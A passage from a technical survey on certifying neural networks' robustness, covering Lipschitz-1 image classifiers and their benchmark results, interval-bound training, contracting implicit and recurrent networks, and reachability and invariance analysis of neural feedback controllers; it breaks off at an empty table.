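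GroupSort, an activation function that sorts the values within small groups of neurons, solves this problem. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the vector's length. With groups of two, a network can turn x into (x, −x)/√2, sort this to get (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and multiply by (1, −1)/√2 to recover |x|. Each step has a Lipschitz constant of 1. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. When that share is one half, this step combined with suitable orthogonal matrices before and after it is equivalent to sorting in pairs.

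A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, can also compensate for what ReLU discards. With θ = 1 and b = 0, the CPL layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

### Margin losses

Fixing the Lipschitz constant at 1 does not by itself produce large margins. Brau and colleagues warn that a Lipschitz-1 network trained without regard to its margin gives certificates that are correct but close to zero. The loss therefore has to include the target radius ε. The network is certified at ε when its margin exceeds √2·ε, so a simple choice is the hinge loss

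max(0, √2·ε − m(u)).

This loss stops falling once the margin reaches the required value. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* instead subtracts √2·Lε from the correct score before computing the cross-entropy, so the loss stays high until the correct class leads by more than that amount.

Several variants adjust how the margin is spread across images and classes. GloRo adds an extra class whose score is the highest rival score plus √2·Lε, and the network certifies an image exactly when this extra class does not have the highest score. EMMA, the loss used for LipNeXt, sets a separate offset for each rival class, so it requires a large margin mainly against the closest one. BRONet (Lai et al., 2025) uses a loss that gives less weight to images that already have a large margin, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the rest.

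### Certified accuracy of Lipschitz-1 networks

Hu and colleagues report the following percentages for CIFAR-10. The radii are ℓ2 distances with pixel values from 0 to 1, so 36/255 is about 0.14 and 108/255 is about 0.42. Some networks were also trained on synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
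|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Synthetic images helped more than a larger network did. Quadrupling the size of LipNeXt without them raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small data set. When synthetic images were used, the largest LipNeXt, which has over seven times as many parameters as BRONet, beat it by 5.5 percentage points in clean accuracy but by only 1.3 in certified accuracy at radius 108/255. Among the networks trained without synthetic images, AOL,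 a design from 2022, had the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, but its clean accuracy was ten points lower.

On ImageNet, the authors trained a separate network for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean / certified, 36/255 | Clean / certified, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
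| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise a gain of 8 points at radius 1.0, but the only earlier network in that comparison is a LiResNet, and their largest network is 40 times its size. At 36/255, LipNeXt with two billion parameters leads the best BRONet by just 0.5 points, although synthetic images helped BRONet. The results do show that Lipschitz-1 networks can train stably at this scale, which earlier designs had not managed.

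Randomized smoothing still certifies far more ImageNet images at radius 1.0 than Lipschitz-1 networks do. Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 64% with it on a small sample. However, a Lipschitz-1 certificate needs only one evaluation of the network and no sampling.

### Training on interval bounds

ℓ2 certificates convert poorly to the ℓ∞ box. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255, so LipNeXt's 55.8% also holds for changes of just under two grey levels. A guarantee of 8/255 would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, four times the largest radius in the table. For ℓ∞ certificates, researchers therefore usually train on bounds computed for the box itself.

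Interval propagation gives a lower bound on each score difference zⱼ over the box. Because the cross-entropy loss rises when any zⱼ falls, substituting these lower bounds into the loss gives an upper bound on the loss at every permitted input. Gradient descent can then reduce this bound. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues developed the method in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018).

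If the earlier function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 2) + 1.5 is the margin of a two-class network, the margin is 0.5 throughout the input range, but its interval lower bound is −0.5. The true loss is log(1 + e^−0.5) = 0.47, while the interval loss is log(1 + e^0.5) = 0.97. The network is already robust, yet smaller weights on the two neurons that cancel would still reduce the interval loss, because they would narrow the computed range. Training on the interval loss therefore moves towards networks whose robustness can be proved with interval bounds.

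Starting with the full interval loss can make training unstable. Random initial weights produce wide output ranges, so the loss says little about how to classify the images. Following Gowal and colleagues, Jafarpour and colleagues use the weighted sum

(1 − κ)·(ordinary loss) + κ·(interval loss).

A warm-up schedule starts κ and ε at 0 and raises both gradually. The network first learns to separate the classes, then has to keep them separated over a growing box.

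### Why looser bounds can train better

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that training on linear relaxations consistently does worse than training on intervals, even though linear relaxations are tighter and one would expect them to give a better training signal. The paper cites two explanations from earlier work.

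Jovanović and colleagues argue that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. For example, consider CROWN's area rule applied to the neuron ReLU(x + t), with x between −1 and 1. If t is just below zero, the lower line has slope 0 and the lower bound is 0. If t is just above zero, the line has slope 1 and the bound drops to almost −1. A tiny change in the bias t can therefore cause a large jump in the loss that the gradient does not reflect. The interval bound is 0 in both cases.

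Mao and colleagues found that interval training makes intervals tighter, while training on other relaxations does not. Interval training moves the weights away from the cancelling paths that make intervals loose. The looseness of intervals on an ordinary network is therefore a poor predictor of their looseness on a network trained with them.

This tightness restricts what the network can compute. No ReLU network can represent |x| with exact interval bounds on every range, and many useful features depend on similar cancellations. Networks trained only with interval bounds are easy to verify but lose substantial clean accuracy.

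### Mixing attacks with bounds

More recent methods combine the two kinds of training. CC-IBP, for example, runs an attack to find the score differences at a harmful input, computes the interval lower limits as well, and evaluates the loss at

(1 − α)·(attack differences) + α·(interval limits).

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is interval training. In the two-neuron example, the margin under attack is 0.5 and the interval bound is −0.5, so α = 0.1 gives a mixed margin of 0.4 and a loss of 0.51. De Palma calls a loss expressive if it increases continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss as α goes from 0 to 1. One can then choose α so that training tightens the intervals only as much as later verification requires.

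After training, a separate verifier proves each claim, usually by branch and bound, so the certificate is valid even though the mixed loss is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Certification is slower than for a network trained only with interval bounds, where one pass of interval propagation is often enough.

Two 2026 methods add knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. Both start from an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture as the student. De Palma trains the student so that, for every input in the box, its last hidden layer stays close to the teacher's values at the original image. The student has much higher certified robustness than the teacher, and better accuracy than a network given the same certified training without a teacher.

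Melis and colleagues match class probabilities instead. Their loss compares the teacher's probabilities on the original image with the student's on an attacked version, and adds the interval loss. For each class, the gradient of the first term with respect to the student's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives an ambiguous image 70% cat and 30% dog, this gradient is zero when the student gives the same probabilities, whereas training on an ordinary "cat" label would keep raising the cat probability towards 100%. In a common set-up, their method raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over matching the hidden layer.

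### Keeping an implicit network contractive

Ordinary training can leave an implicit network without a unique solution, and its loss then has no definite value. We can prevent this by computing A from unconstrained matrices so that, whatever their values, μ(A) ≤ γ for a chosen γ below 1.

For the ℓ2 measure, *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* uses

A = γI − WᵀW − Z + Zᵀ,

where W and Z are arbitrary square matrices. The part −Z + Zᵀ is skew-symmetric, so it disappears from the symmetric part of A, which is γI − WᵀW. Since WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues, no eigenvalue of the symmetric part exceeds γ, and therefore μ₂(A) ≤ γ. Every matrix that satisfies this condition has this form, because γI minus its symmetric part has no negative eigenvalues and so equals WᵀW for some W.

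For the ℓ∞ measure with equal norm weights, Jafarpour and colleagues use

A = T − diag(|T|1) + γI,

where T is an arbitrary square matrix, 1 is a vector of ones, and diag(|T|1) is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of |T|. The formula lowers each diagonal entry by the sum of the absolute values in its row. Adding the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries, as μ∞ does, then leaves

tᵢᵢ − |tᵢᵢ| + γ

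for row i, which is never more than γ.

The two-neuron matrix from the earlier sections, which has μ∞(A) = 1/2, can serve as a check. Let γ = 1/2 and

T = [ −1/4 , −1/4 ; 3/4 , 0 ].

The absolute row sums are 1/2 and 3/4, so

A = [ −1/4 − 1/2 + 1/2 , −1/4 ; 3/4 , 0 − 3/4 + 1/2 ] = [ −1/4 , −1/4 ; 3/4 , −1/4 ],

which is the original matrix. Its first row gives −1/4 + 1/4 = 0, and its second gives −1/4 + 3/4 = 1/2, the chosen limit. Replacing the 0 in T with any positive number gives the same A, because tᵢᵢ − |tᵢᵢ| is zero for all of them. The gradient with respect to a positive tᵢᵢ is therefore also zero, so it makes sense to start training with negative diagonal entries in T.

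This formula also works for convolutional implicit networks. A convolution with wrap-around edges corresponds to a circulant matrix, in which each row is a shifted copy of the one above. A is circulant whenever T is.

The 2022 review by Jafarpour and colleagues extends the formula to unequal norm weights by multiplying entry tᵢⱼ by ηⱼ/ηᵢ, but under the review's definition of the weighted norm, the factor should be ηᵢ/ηⱼ. The printed formula therefore bounds the measure for the weights 1/ηᵢ instead of ηᵢ. The network still has a unique solution, but μ∞ evaluated with the weights ηᵢ could exceed γ.

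For ReLU networks, training with unequal weights ηᵢ in μ∞ adds no new functions, though it may change how easily gradient descent finds a good one. Measuring neuron i in units of ηᵢ changes A to a matrix with entries aᵢⱼηⱼ/ηᵢ, and rescaling B, b and C to match keeps the network's function the same. The ordinary μ∞ of the rescaled network equals the weighted μ∞ of the original.

### Building in the Lipschitz constant

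A limit on μ(A) guarantees a unique solution but leaves B and C free, so the output can still be very sensitive to the input. *Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* also fixes an ℓ2 Lipschitz bound L in advance. Its condition follows from the quadratic constraint used in LipSDP. Let Λ be a diagonal matrix of positive weights, d the change in the input and δ the change in the state. Adding up the weighted constraints over all the neurons gives

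δ·(2Λ − ΛA − AᵀΛ)δ ≤ 2δ·ΛBd ≤ ‖BᵀΛδ‖²/L + L‖d‖².

Suppose 2Λ − ΛA − AᵀΛ equals (CᵀC + ΛBBᵀΛ)/L plus a matrix with only positive eigenvalues. The left side is then at least ‖Cδ‖²/L + ‖BᵀΛδ‖²/L. Subtracting ‖BᵀΛδ‖²/L from both sides and simplifying gives the required bound, ‖Cδ‖ ≤ L‖d‖.

To guarantee this during training, one can choose B, C, Λ and L freely and compute

A = I − ½Λ⁻¹((CᵀC + ΛBBᵀΛ)/L + VᵀV + S − Sᵀ),

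where V and S are free square matrices and V is invertible. For a single neuron with B = C = Λ = 1, letting V approach zero gives A = 1 − 1/L. Setting L = 2 gives the weight 0.5 from the first implicit example, and L = 1/4 gives the self-damping weight −3. In both cases L is the neuron's exact Lipschitz constant.

Jafarpour and colleagues use the μ∞ condition and add a penalty to the loss instead of fixing L. Their Lipschitz bound contains the product ‖B‖∞‖C‖∞, which they replace with the larger quantity (‖B‖∞² + ‖C‖∞²)/2 because it is easier to minimise. On MNIST, a penalty weight of 10⁻⁵ reduced the Lipschitz bound by two orders of magnitude.

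Gradient descent also needs the derivative of the solution. Storing every solver step would take a lot of memory, but the derivative satisfies its own fixed-point equation,

G = D(AG + I),

where D is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes and G describes how the state responds to a small change in each neuron's input. For x = ReLU(0.5x + u) with the neuron on, the equation is G = 0.5G + 1, so G = 2. The condition μ∞(A) < 1 guarantees that this equation has one solution and that the averaged iteration finds it, so the backward pass is as reliable as the forward one.

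### The MNIST experiments

In 2021, Jafarpour and colleagues compared three constraints on implicit networks with 100 ReLU neurons, trained for ten passes through MNIST. The accuracies are the best values in each run, averaged over five runs.

| Constraint | Clean accuracy | Training time per pass |
|---|---|---|
| μ∞(A) ≤ 0.95 | 97.72% | 9.8 s |
| μ₂(A) ≤ 0.95 | 97.62% | 9.5 s |
| ‖A‖∞ ≤ 0.95 | 97.21% | 5.8 s |

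The two matrix-measure networks differ in accuracy by ten images in 10,000, too few to favour either. The network with the norm constraint misclassified about 50 more images than the μ∞ network, which fits the theory, since the norm test excludes strongly self-damping neurons. These accuracies are for unaltered images and don't measure robustness.

The 2022 review tested training on bounds from the embedding network. Jafarpour and colleagues compared two networks, both satisfying μ∞(A) ≤ 0 and trained for 40 passes. They trained one with the ordinary loss throughout. They trained the other with that loss for the first ten passes, then raised ε from 0 to 0.1 and κ from 0 to 0.75 over the next ten and kept these values to the end.

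| Training loss | Certified at ℓ∞ radius 0.1 | Correct under projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8.04% |
| With embedding bounds | 83.13% | 85.84% |

Both networks were contractive, but the one with ordinary training was not robust, because a limit on μ∞(A) does not force the margin to be large. Training on the bounds moved the decision boundary away from the images and made the embedding tight on this network. Only 2.7% of the images were classified correctly under attack but not certified, whereas this gap was very large for a network trained with a Lipschitz penalty.

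Training on the bounds took 23.9 seconds per pass, compared with 9.8 for the Lipschitz penalty. These early experiments are good evidence that the training method works, but not that it scales, because they used small grey-scale digits and a network with 100 hidden neurons, which is much smaller than current Lipschitz-1 image classifiers.

### The cost in accuracy

Certifiable networks are less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary ones. LipNeXt's 57% accuracy on ImageNet is far below what standard classifiers achieve. De Palma reports that the best networks trained for ℓ∞ certificates have worse accuracy and robustness than adversarially trained networks. In the 2022 MNIST experiments, a stronger Lipschitz penalty raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

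A Lipschitz constant of 1 does not rule out the complicated boundaries that good classifiers need. Dividing all the scores of a network by its Lipschitz constant L, if L is finite, gives a network with constant 1 and the same decision boundaries. For two classes, Brau and colleagues note that the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a score with Lipschitz constant 1. Its certificate is exact at every input, so in principle a Lipschitz-1 network can have any boundary and certify the full distance to it.

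Some architectures might still be unable to represent such functions. Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that GroupSort networks with suitable norm constraints can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region, and Murari and colleagues proved the same for residual ReLU networks in 2025. Both results cover only functions with a single output, and Brau and colleagues describe the multi-output case as open. The GroupSort proof also uses ℓ∞ norms, whereas most Lipschitz certificates use ℓ2 norms. Neither theorem establishes whether gradient descent will find a good approximation.

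The LipNeXt results suggest that much of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the radius itself. With the same architecture, the two-billion-parameter network had a clean accuracy of 57.0% when trained for radius 36/255 but 41.0% when trained for radius 1.0. Training for a larger margin makes the network misclassify more of the images that lie close to another class.

Limited capacity and data also contribute. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1.0, Hu and colleagues increased the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, so the smaller networks had been underfitting. Adding depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers barely changed certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set on CIFAR-10 adds about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, each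 further gain of that size would require doubling the training set again.

The objection applies more strongly to training on intervals, because rescaling the scores does not remove the restriction on cancelling paths. Mixed losses relax that restriction and recover some accuracy, but a slower verifier then has to do more of the proof.

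## Extending the guarantee to systems that evolve in time

The certificates so far concern one input and one output. A recurrent network reads a sequence of inputs and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. A neural differential equation uses a network to compute how fast a state changes. When a network steers a vehicle, each output moves the vehicle and so changes the network's next input. In all these systems an early error can carry into later inputs, so a bound on one evaluation of the network is of little use for predicting the state after a thousand steps.

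A certificate for a system that evolves in time has to cover a whole trajectory, the path that the state follows. Contraction bounds the distance between a disturbed trajectory and an undisturbed one. Order preservation gives limits on each component of the state, which together enclose the reachable set.

### How far a disturbance can push the state

Suppose the state follows dx/dt = f(x, u). Let the one-sided Lipschitz constant of f in x be at most −c for some positive c, and let a change of size δ in u change f by at most ℓδ. Take two trajectories whose inputs never differ by more than δ, and let r(t) be the distance between them. Over a short time h, the dynamics multiply this distance by at most 1 − ch, and the difference in inputs adds at most hℓδ. Up to terms that vanish faster than h,

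r(t + h) ≤ (1 − ch)·r(t) + hℓδ.

Dividing by h and letting h go to zero gives dr/dt ≤ −cr + ℓδ, and therefore

r(t) ≤ e^(−ct)·r(0) + (ℓδ/c)(1 − e^(−ct)).

The initial error decays, leaving an error of at most ℓδ/c. With c = 2, ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.05, however long the system runs and however the disturbance varies within its limit. Under a constant disturbance of 0.1, the error in the system dx/dt = −2x + u converges to 0.05, so the bound cannot be improved without further information.

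An ordinary Lipschitz constant gives a much weaker result. If we know only that f has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in x, the −c in the derivation becomes +2. Two trajectories that start together could then be 24 million apart after ten time units.

The earlier bound on the state of an implicit network is a special case, with c = 1 − max(μ∞(A), 0) and ℓ = ‖B‖∞. The time-dependent bound also covers inputs that keep changing before the state has settled.

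Contraction limits a system's memory. Trajectories with the same input approach each other, so the effect of the initial state fades. The effect of old inputs also fades, because they influence the present only through the state. A latch, a circuit that holds a 0 or a 1 after its input returns to rest, has two lasting states for the same input, so it cannot be contracting in any norm.

### One simulation that encloses all the others

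The contraction bound allows the same error in every direction and uses the worst rate anywhere in the region. Monotonicity can give tighter bounds. In a monotone system, a larger starting state and a larger input never lead to a smaller state later. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) recalls the classical result that two simulations are then enough to bound every possible state, one from the lowest starting state with the lowest input and one from the highest starting state with the highest input.

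Most systems are not monotone, but doubling restores order, as it did for implicit networks. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, give the tightest such embedding. For a system dx/dt = f(x, w) with disturbance w, the limits on component i follow

dx̲ᵢ/dt = min fᵢ(z, w) over all z in the box with zᵢ = x̲ᵢ,

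dx̄ᵢ/dt = max fᵢ(z, w) over all z in the box with zᵢ = x̄ᵢ,

where the box is the current range from x̲ to x̄ and w takes all its permitted values. A state with n components becomes a system with 2n, and a single simulation of it replaces infinitely many simulations of the original.

When a trajectory touches the lower face for component i, the trajectory's rate of change in that component is one of the values in the minimum. The face therefore moves down at least as fast as the trajectory, so the trajectory cannot get below it.

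Any lower bound on the minimum also works and only makes the box wider. Unlike the embedding of an implicit network, this embedding gives a definite result without contraction because it is simulated over a finite time, but contraction determines whether the box stays small.

### A shrinking set inside a growing box

The system dx/dt = Ax with

A = [ −a , 1 ; −1 , −a ]

rotates the state around the origin at one radian per unit of time and pulls it inwards at rate a. The symmetric part of A is −aI, so μ₂(A) = −a and the system contracts in ℓ2 for every positive a. In ℓ∞, each row gives −a + 1, so μ∞(A) = 1 − a.

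Suppose a = 0.5 and both components start between −1 and 1. By t = 4, every trajectory's distance from the origin has shrunk to e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 times its initial value. In the embedding, the upper limit s on each component follows ds/dt = (1 − a)s, so each side of the box has grown by a factor of e² ≈ 7.39.

The error builds up over time rather than coming from the box shape itself, since the smallest upright box around the true states at t = 4 has a half-width of only 0.19. After a small turn, the square of possible states needs a slightly larger upright square to contain it. The embedding then tracks every state in the larger square, including states that no trajectory has reached. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) use the established term "wrapping effect" for this build-up in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*.

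The simplest remedy is to use the ℓ2 norm. One simulation follows the centre of a ball, and the contraction bound gives its radius, which shrinks by the true factor of 0.135.

Changing coordinates can also help, but a fixed linear change cannot help this system. Such a change preserves the trace −2a and the determinant a² + 1, so the new matrix has diagonal entries −a + d and −a − d for some d, and off-diagonal entries whose product is −(1 + d²). The growth rate of the embedding is the largest eigenvalue after replacing the off-diagonal entries with their absolute values. This equals −a + √(1 + 2d²), which is at least 1 − a. In coordinates that rotate with the system, the equation becomes dy/dt = −ay, so the box shrinks at the true rate.

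A polytope, a shape whose flat faces can point in any direction, can fit the motion better than a box. In a regular polygon with k sides, each at distance s from the origin, the rotation pushes a state at the end of a side outwards at speed s·tan(π/k), while the damping pulls it in at speed a·s. The polygon therefore shrinks whenever tan(π/k) is below a.

| Shape that the calculation follows | Size at t = 4, relative to the start |
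|---|---|
| Square | 7.39 |
| Regular octagon | 0.71 |
| Regular polygon with 16 sides | 0.30 |
| Disc | 0.135 |

The octagon needs four pairs of limits instead of two, which adds little work in two dimensions. With many state variables, it is hard to choose which directions to add.

Partitioning divides the starting box, encloses each part separately and takes the union. Cutting each side of the starting square into ten gives 100 boxes. Each box still grows by a factor of 7.39, but its half-width only increases from 0.1 to 0.74, and its centre follows an exact trajectory towards the origin. The union reaches at most 0.91 in either component, compared with 7.39 without partitioning. As with splitting a network's inputs, this is practical only when few components need cutting.

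Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore split boxes only where and when needed. Their algorithm simulates a box for part of the time between two controller updates and estimates how wide it will become. If the estimate exceeds a chosen limit, the algorithm goes back and splits the box. The new boxes can reuse the old box's bounds on the network, which avoids repeating the most computationally demanding step. On one benchmark, the algorithm produced enclosures 33% more accurate than those of the best earlier partitioning methods, in a quarter of the time.

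### Recurrent networks that are contracting by construction

One can also choose a network whose trajectories converge whatever its weights are. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, place an implicit network inside a recurrent one. At each step, the recurrent equilibrium network, or REN, solves

w = σ(D₁₁w + C₁x + D₁₂u + b_v)

for the neuron outputs w, where σ is the activation function. It then computes the next state as Ax + B₁w + B₂u + b_x, and its output is another linear combination of x, w and u plus a constant.

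Every REN in the family is contracting. If two copies receive the same inputs but start in different states, the distance between them after t steps is at most Kαᵗ times the initial distance, for some K and some α below 1. The designer can also set a Lipschitz bound γ in advance. For two copies that start in the same state,

‖change in the output sequence‖ ≤ γ·‖change in the input sequence‖,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squares over all steps. This limits the total change over time. If the input changes by δ at each of T steps, its total change is δ√T, so γ alone limits the last output's change only to γδ√T. For a persistent disturbance, a bound of the form ℓδ/c is more informative.

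Training needs no constraints, because a formula turns any set of free parameters into weights with these properties. The condition that makes the network contracting also guarantees that the equation for w has exactly one solution, as *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out.

Revay and colleagues tested RENs on vibration measurements from an F-16 on the ground, where the task was to predict the aircraft's response. Every model had about 118,000 parameters. The table shows a version in which no neuron depends on itself, so w can be computed without an iterative solver. The second row gives the largest sensitivity found by a search for harmful inputs.

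| Guaranteed bound γ | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity found | 8.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 44.9 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| Prediction error | 30.0% | 25.7% | 20.1% | 18.5% | 17.2% | 16.2% |

The small bounds are nearly tight, since inputs found by the search reached 88% of the limit at γ = 10. They also reduce accuracy, and the error nearly doubles from the last column to the first. Two ordinary recurrent models had sensitivities of 980 and 290. The contracting networks were less sensitive even without a set bound, and they predicted slightly better than the best ordinary model.

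A second use is state estimation, in which a system called an observer reconstructs a hidden state from a few measurements. If the observer is contracting and the true state is one of its possible trajectories, its estimate converges to the true state from any starting point. In practice, a trained observer reproduces the true motion only approximately. Revay and colleagues show that if its one-step error is at most ρ everywhere, the error in its estimate eventually stays at or below 2ρ/(1 − α) times a factor that depends on the norm. This bound is the discrete-time counterpart of ℓδ/c, and the factor of 2 allows for what remains of the initial error.

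The example was a chemical reaction spreading along a line, with 51 grid points and one sensor in the middle. The observer started from a wrong state and quickly converged to the right one, while a plain simulation from the same wrong state never did. The construction guarantees contraction but not ρ. Training measures the one-step error only at sampled states, so guaranteeing accuracy would require a separate bound on that error at other states.

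The third use is control. If a linear plant (the system under control) has a suitable standard controller, adding a correction from any contracting network keeps the loop stable. Revay and colleagues generated a random contracting network with 500 neurons and trained only its output weights. The resulting controller reacted strongly to small disturbances and less strongly to large ones, because the control signal had to stay within a limit. The stability guarantee covers all disturbances, but training enforced the signal limit only on the test signals.

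### Faster successors

Solving an equation at every step makes RENs slow. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, remove D₁₁ and replace the activation function with any feedforward network φ whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. With a single state x, and leaving out the inputs, the next state is

ax + bφ(kx).

One step multiplies the distance between two states by at most |a| + |bk|, so the model is contracting if this number is below 1. To ensure this, choose k, a number β and a 2×2 matrix X freely, and let

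H = XᵀX + εI + diag(k², β²), e = (h₁₁ + h₂₂)/2, a = h₂₁/e, b = β/e,

where ε is a small positive constant. Subtracting diag(k², β²) from H leaves a matrix with only positive eigenvalues, so h₂₁² < (h₁₁ − k²)(h₂₂ − β²). A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, which gives |h₂₁| < e − (k² + β²)/2 ≤ e − |kβ|. Dividing by e yields |a| + |bk| < 1. The general formula does the same with matrices.

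Barbara and colleagues compared the two designs at similar parameter counts on a current graphics processor. The first three rows give the time for one step, and the last two give the time to read a whole image pixel by pixel.

| Task | REN | R2DN | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft vibration | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4 |
| Observer | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0 |
| Feedback control | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7 |
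| MNIST, pixels in shuffled order | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5 |

R2DN was slightly less accurate than the REN on the vibration and CIFAR-10 tasks but performed better as an observer. Its speed-up is partly due to the hardware, because the REN computed its neurons one after another, which graphics processors do inefficiently. All the tested models were contracting but had no set Lipschitz bound. The formula for bounded models also drops the direct linear path from input to output, and Barbara and colleagues warn that this may limit a model with a tight bound. The experiments therefore show that contraction can be built in with little computation, but they do not yet show this for small values of γ.

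*Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) extends RENs to models whose inverse is also contracting. Such a model can recover an input sequence from the outputs without amplifying errors over time.

### Controllers and plants that react to each other

In most applications the plant already exists and only the controller is a network. A verifier can bound the controller's output over the current box of states with interval propagation or CROWN, then use this range in the plant's equations. Bounding the two separately ignores how the controller's output depends on the state, so it can hide the controller's intended effect on the plant.

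Jafarpour and colleagues show this with a linear example:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

Suppose we want to prove that the state never leaves the box |x₁| ≤ p, |x₂| ≤ q. The controller outputs u = 3q at (0, −q), so its range over the box includes 3q. An analysis that keeps only the range must also allow u = 3q at (0, q), where dx₂/dt would be −2q + 3q = q and the state would leave through the top. This happens for every p and q, so the analysis cannot prove that any box is safe, even though the plant is stable on its own and the controller makes it converge faster.

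A better method bounds the controller separately on each face. On the top face, x₂ equals q in both equations, so the controller contributes at most 3p − 3q and the plant at most p − 2q. The state therefore cannot leave through this face if 4p ≤ 5q. This bound still treats the two occurrences of x₁ as separate variables. Substituting the controller's formula first combines them, giving dx₂/dt = −2x₁ − 5x₂, and the condition weakens to 2p ≤ 5q. The side faces require q ≤ 2p in both cases. For example, a box with p = 2 and q = 1 passes only after the substitution.

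A neural controller has no simple formula to substitute into the plant's equations, so Jafarpour and colleagues insert CROWN's linear bounds instead, together with bounds on the plant's partial derivatives. Terms in the same state variable can then cancel. This takes more computation than bounding each face, but far less than tracking more complicated sets. They tested the method on platoons of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

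Real controllers usually update at fixed intervals and hold their output constant in between, so they cannot react to changes between updates. Harapanahalli and colleagues include this delay in their analysis. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) extends the embedding to another family of controllers by first approximating them with a neural network. A guarantee for the original controller must therefore account for the approximation error.

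### Sets that the state never leaves

Simulating the embedding covers only a limited time, but proving that a set is invariant covers all future times, because no trajectory that starts in an invariant set ever leaves it. For a box, the proof takes one evaluation of the embedding's right-hand side. If no lower limit is falling and no upper limit is rising, the system's vector field points inwards or along the boundary on every face, so the box is invariant.

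Many mechanical systems have no invariant box at all. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, take a mass with position x₁ and velocity x₂, and let the controller choose the force u:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u.

At the corner (1, 1) of the box from −1 to 1, the position is at its limit and the velocity is positive, so the state leaves the box whatever the force is. If the force is u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, a change of coordinates splits the system into two independent variables that decay at rates 1 and 2. Every box around the origin in the new coordinates is invariant, and each is a parallelogram in the original coordinates.

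Another way is to cut off the bad corner by adding the constraint |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1 to the original box. When x₁ = 1, the new constraint forces x₂ ≤ 0, so the position can no longer rise. When x₂ = 1, x₁ lies between −1 and 0, so dx₂/dt is at most −1. On the slanted face x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum x₁ + x₂ falls at a rate of 2.

Harapanahalli and Coogan apply the embedding to such a polytope by giving each constraint its own variable. Here y = (x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂), and the polytope becomes a box in three dimensions. Ordinary intervals would ignore the relation y₃ = y₁ + y₂ and bring back the corner, so the method uses the relation to narrow the range on every face. The two original states can be computed from the three variables in more than one way, and the choice is trained to give the tightest bounds.

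The training loss penalises every limit that moves in the wrong direction. Gradient descent adjusts the controller and the choice of formula together, and the program checks all the signs after each step. When all the signs are correct, the polytope is invariant for every disturbance in the permitted range, although the loss alone does not guarantee this.

One test used a Segway model with three states and an uncertainty of 2% in each of 11 physical parameters. Preparing the program took 139 seconds and training took 11.4 seconds. FI-ODE, an earlier method that checks sample points on the boundary of the set, took 2,758 seconds. But the faster method proved safety for a polytope with a volume of only 0.00152, about 100 times smaller than FI-ODE's set, which had a volume of 0.158. Harapanahalli and Coogan suggest that the polytope is so small because they fix it before training.

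The other test scales up a platoon in which all vehicles use the same small network and disturbances change each acceleration by up to 10%.

| Vehicles | State variables | Preparation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
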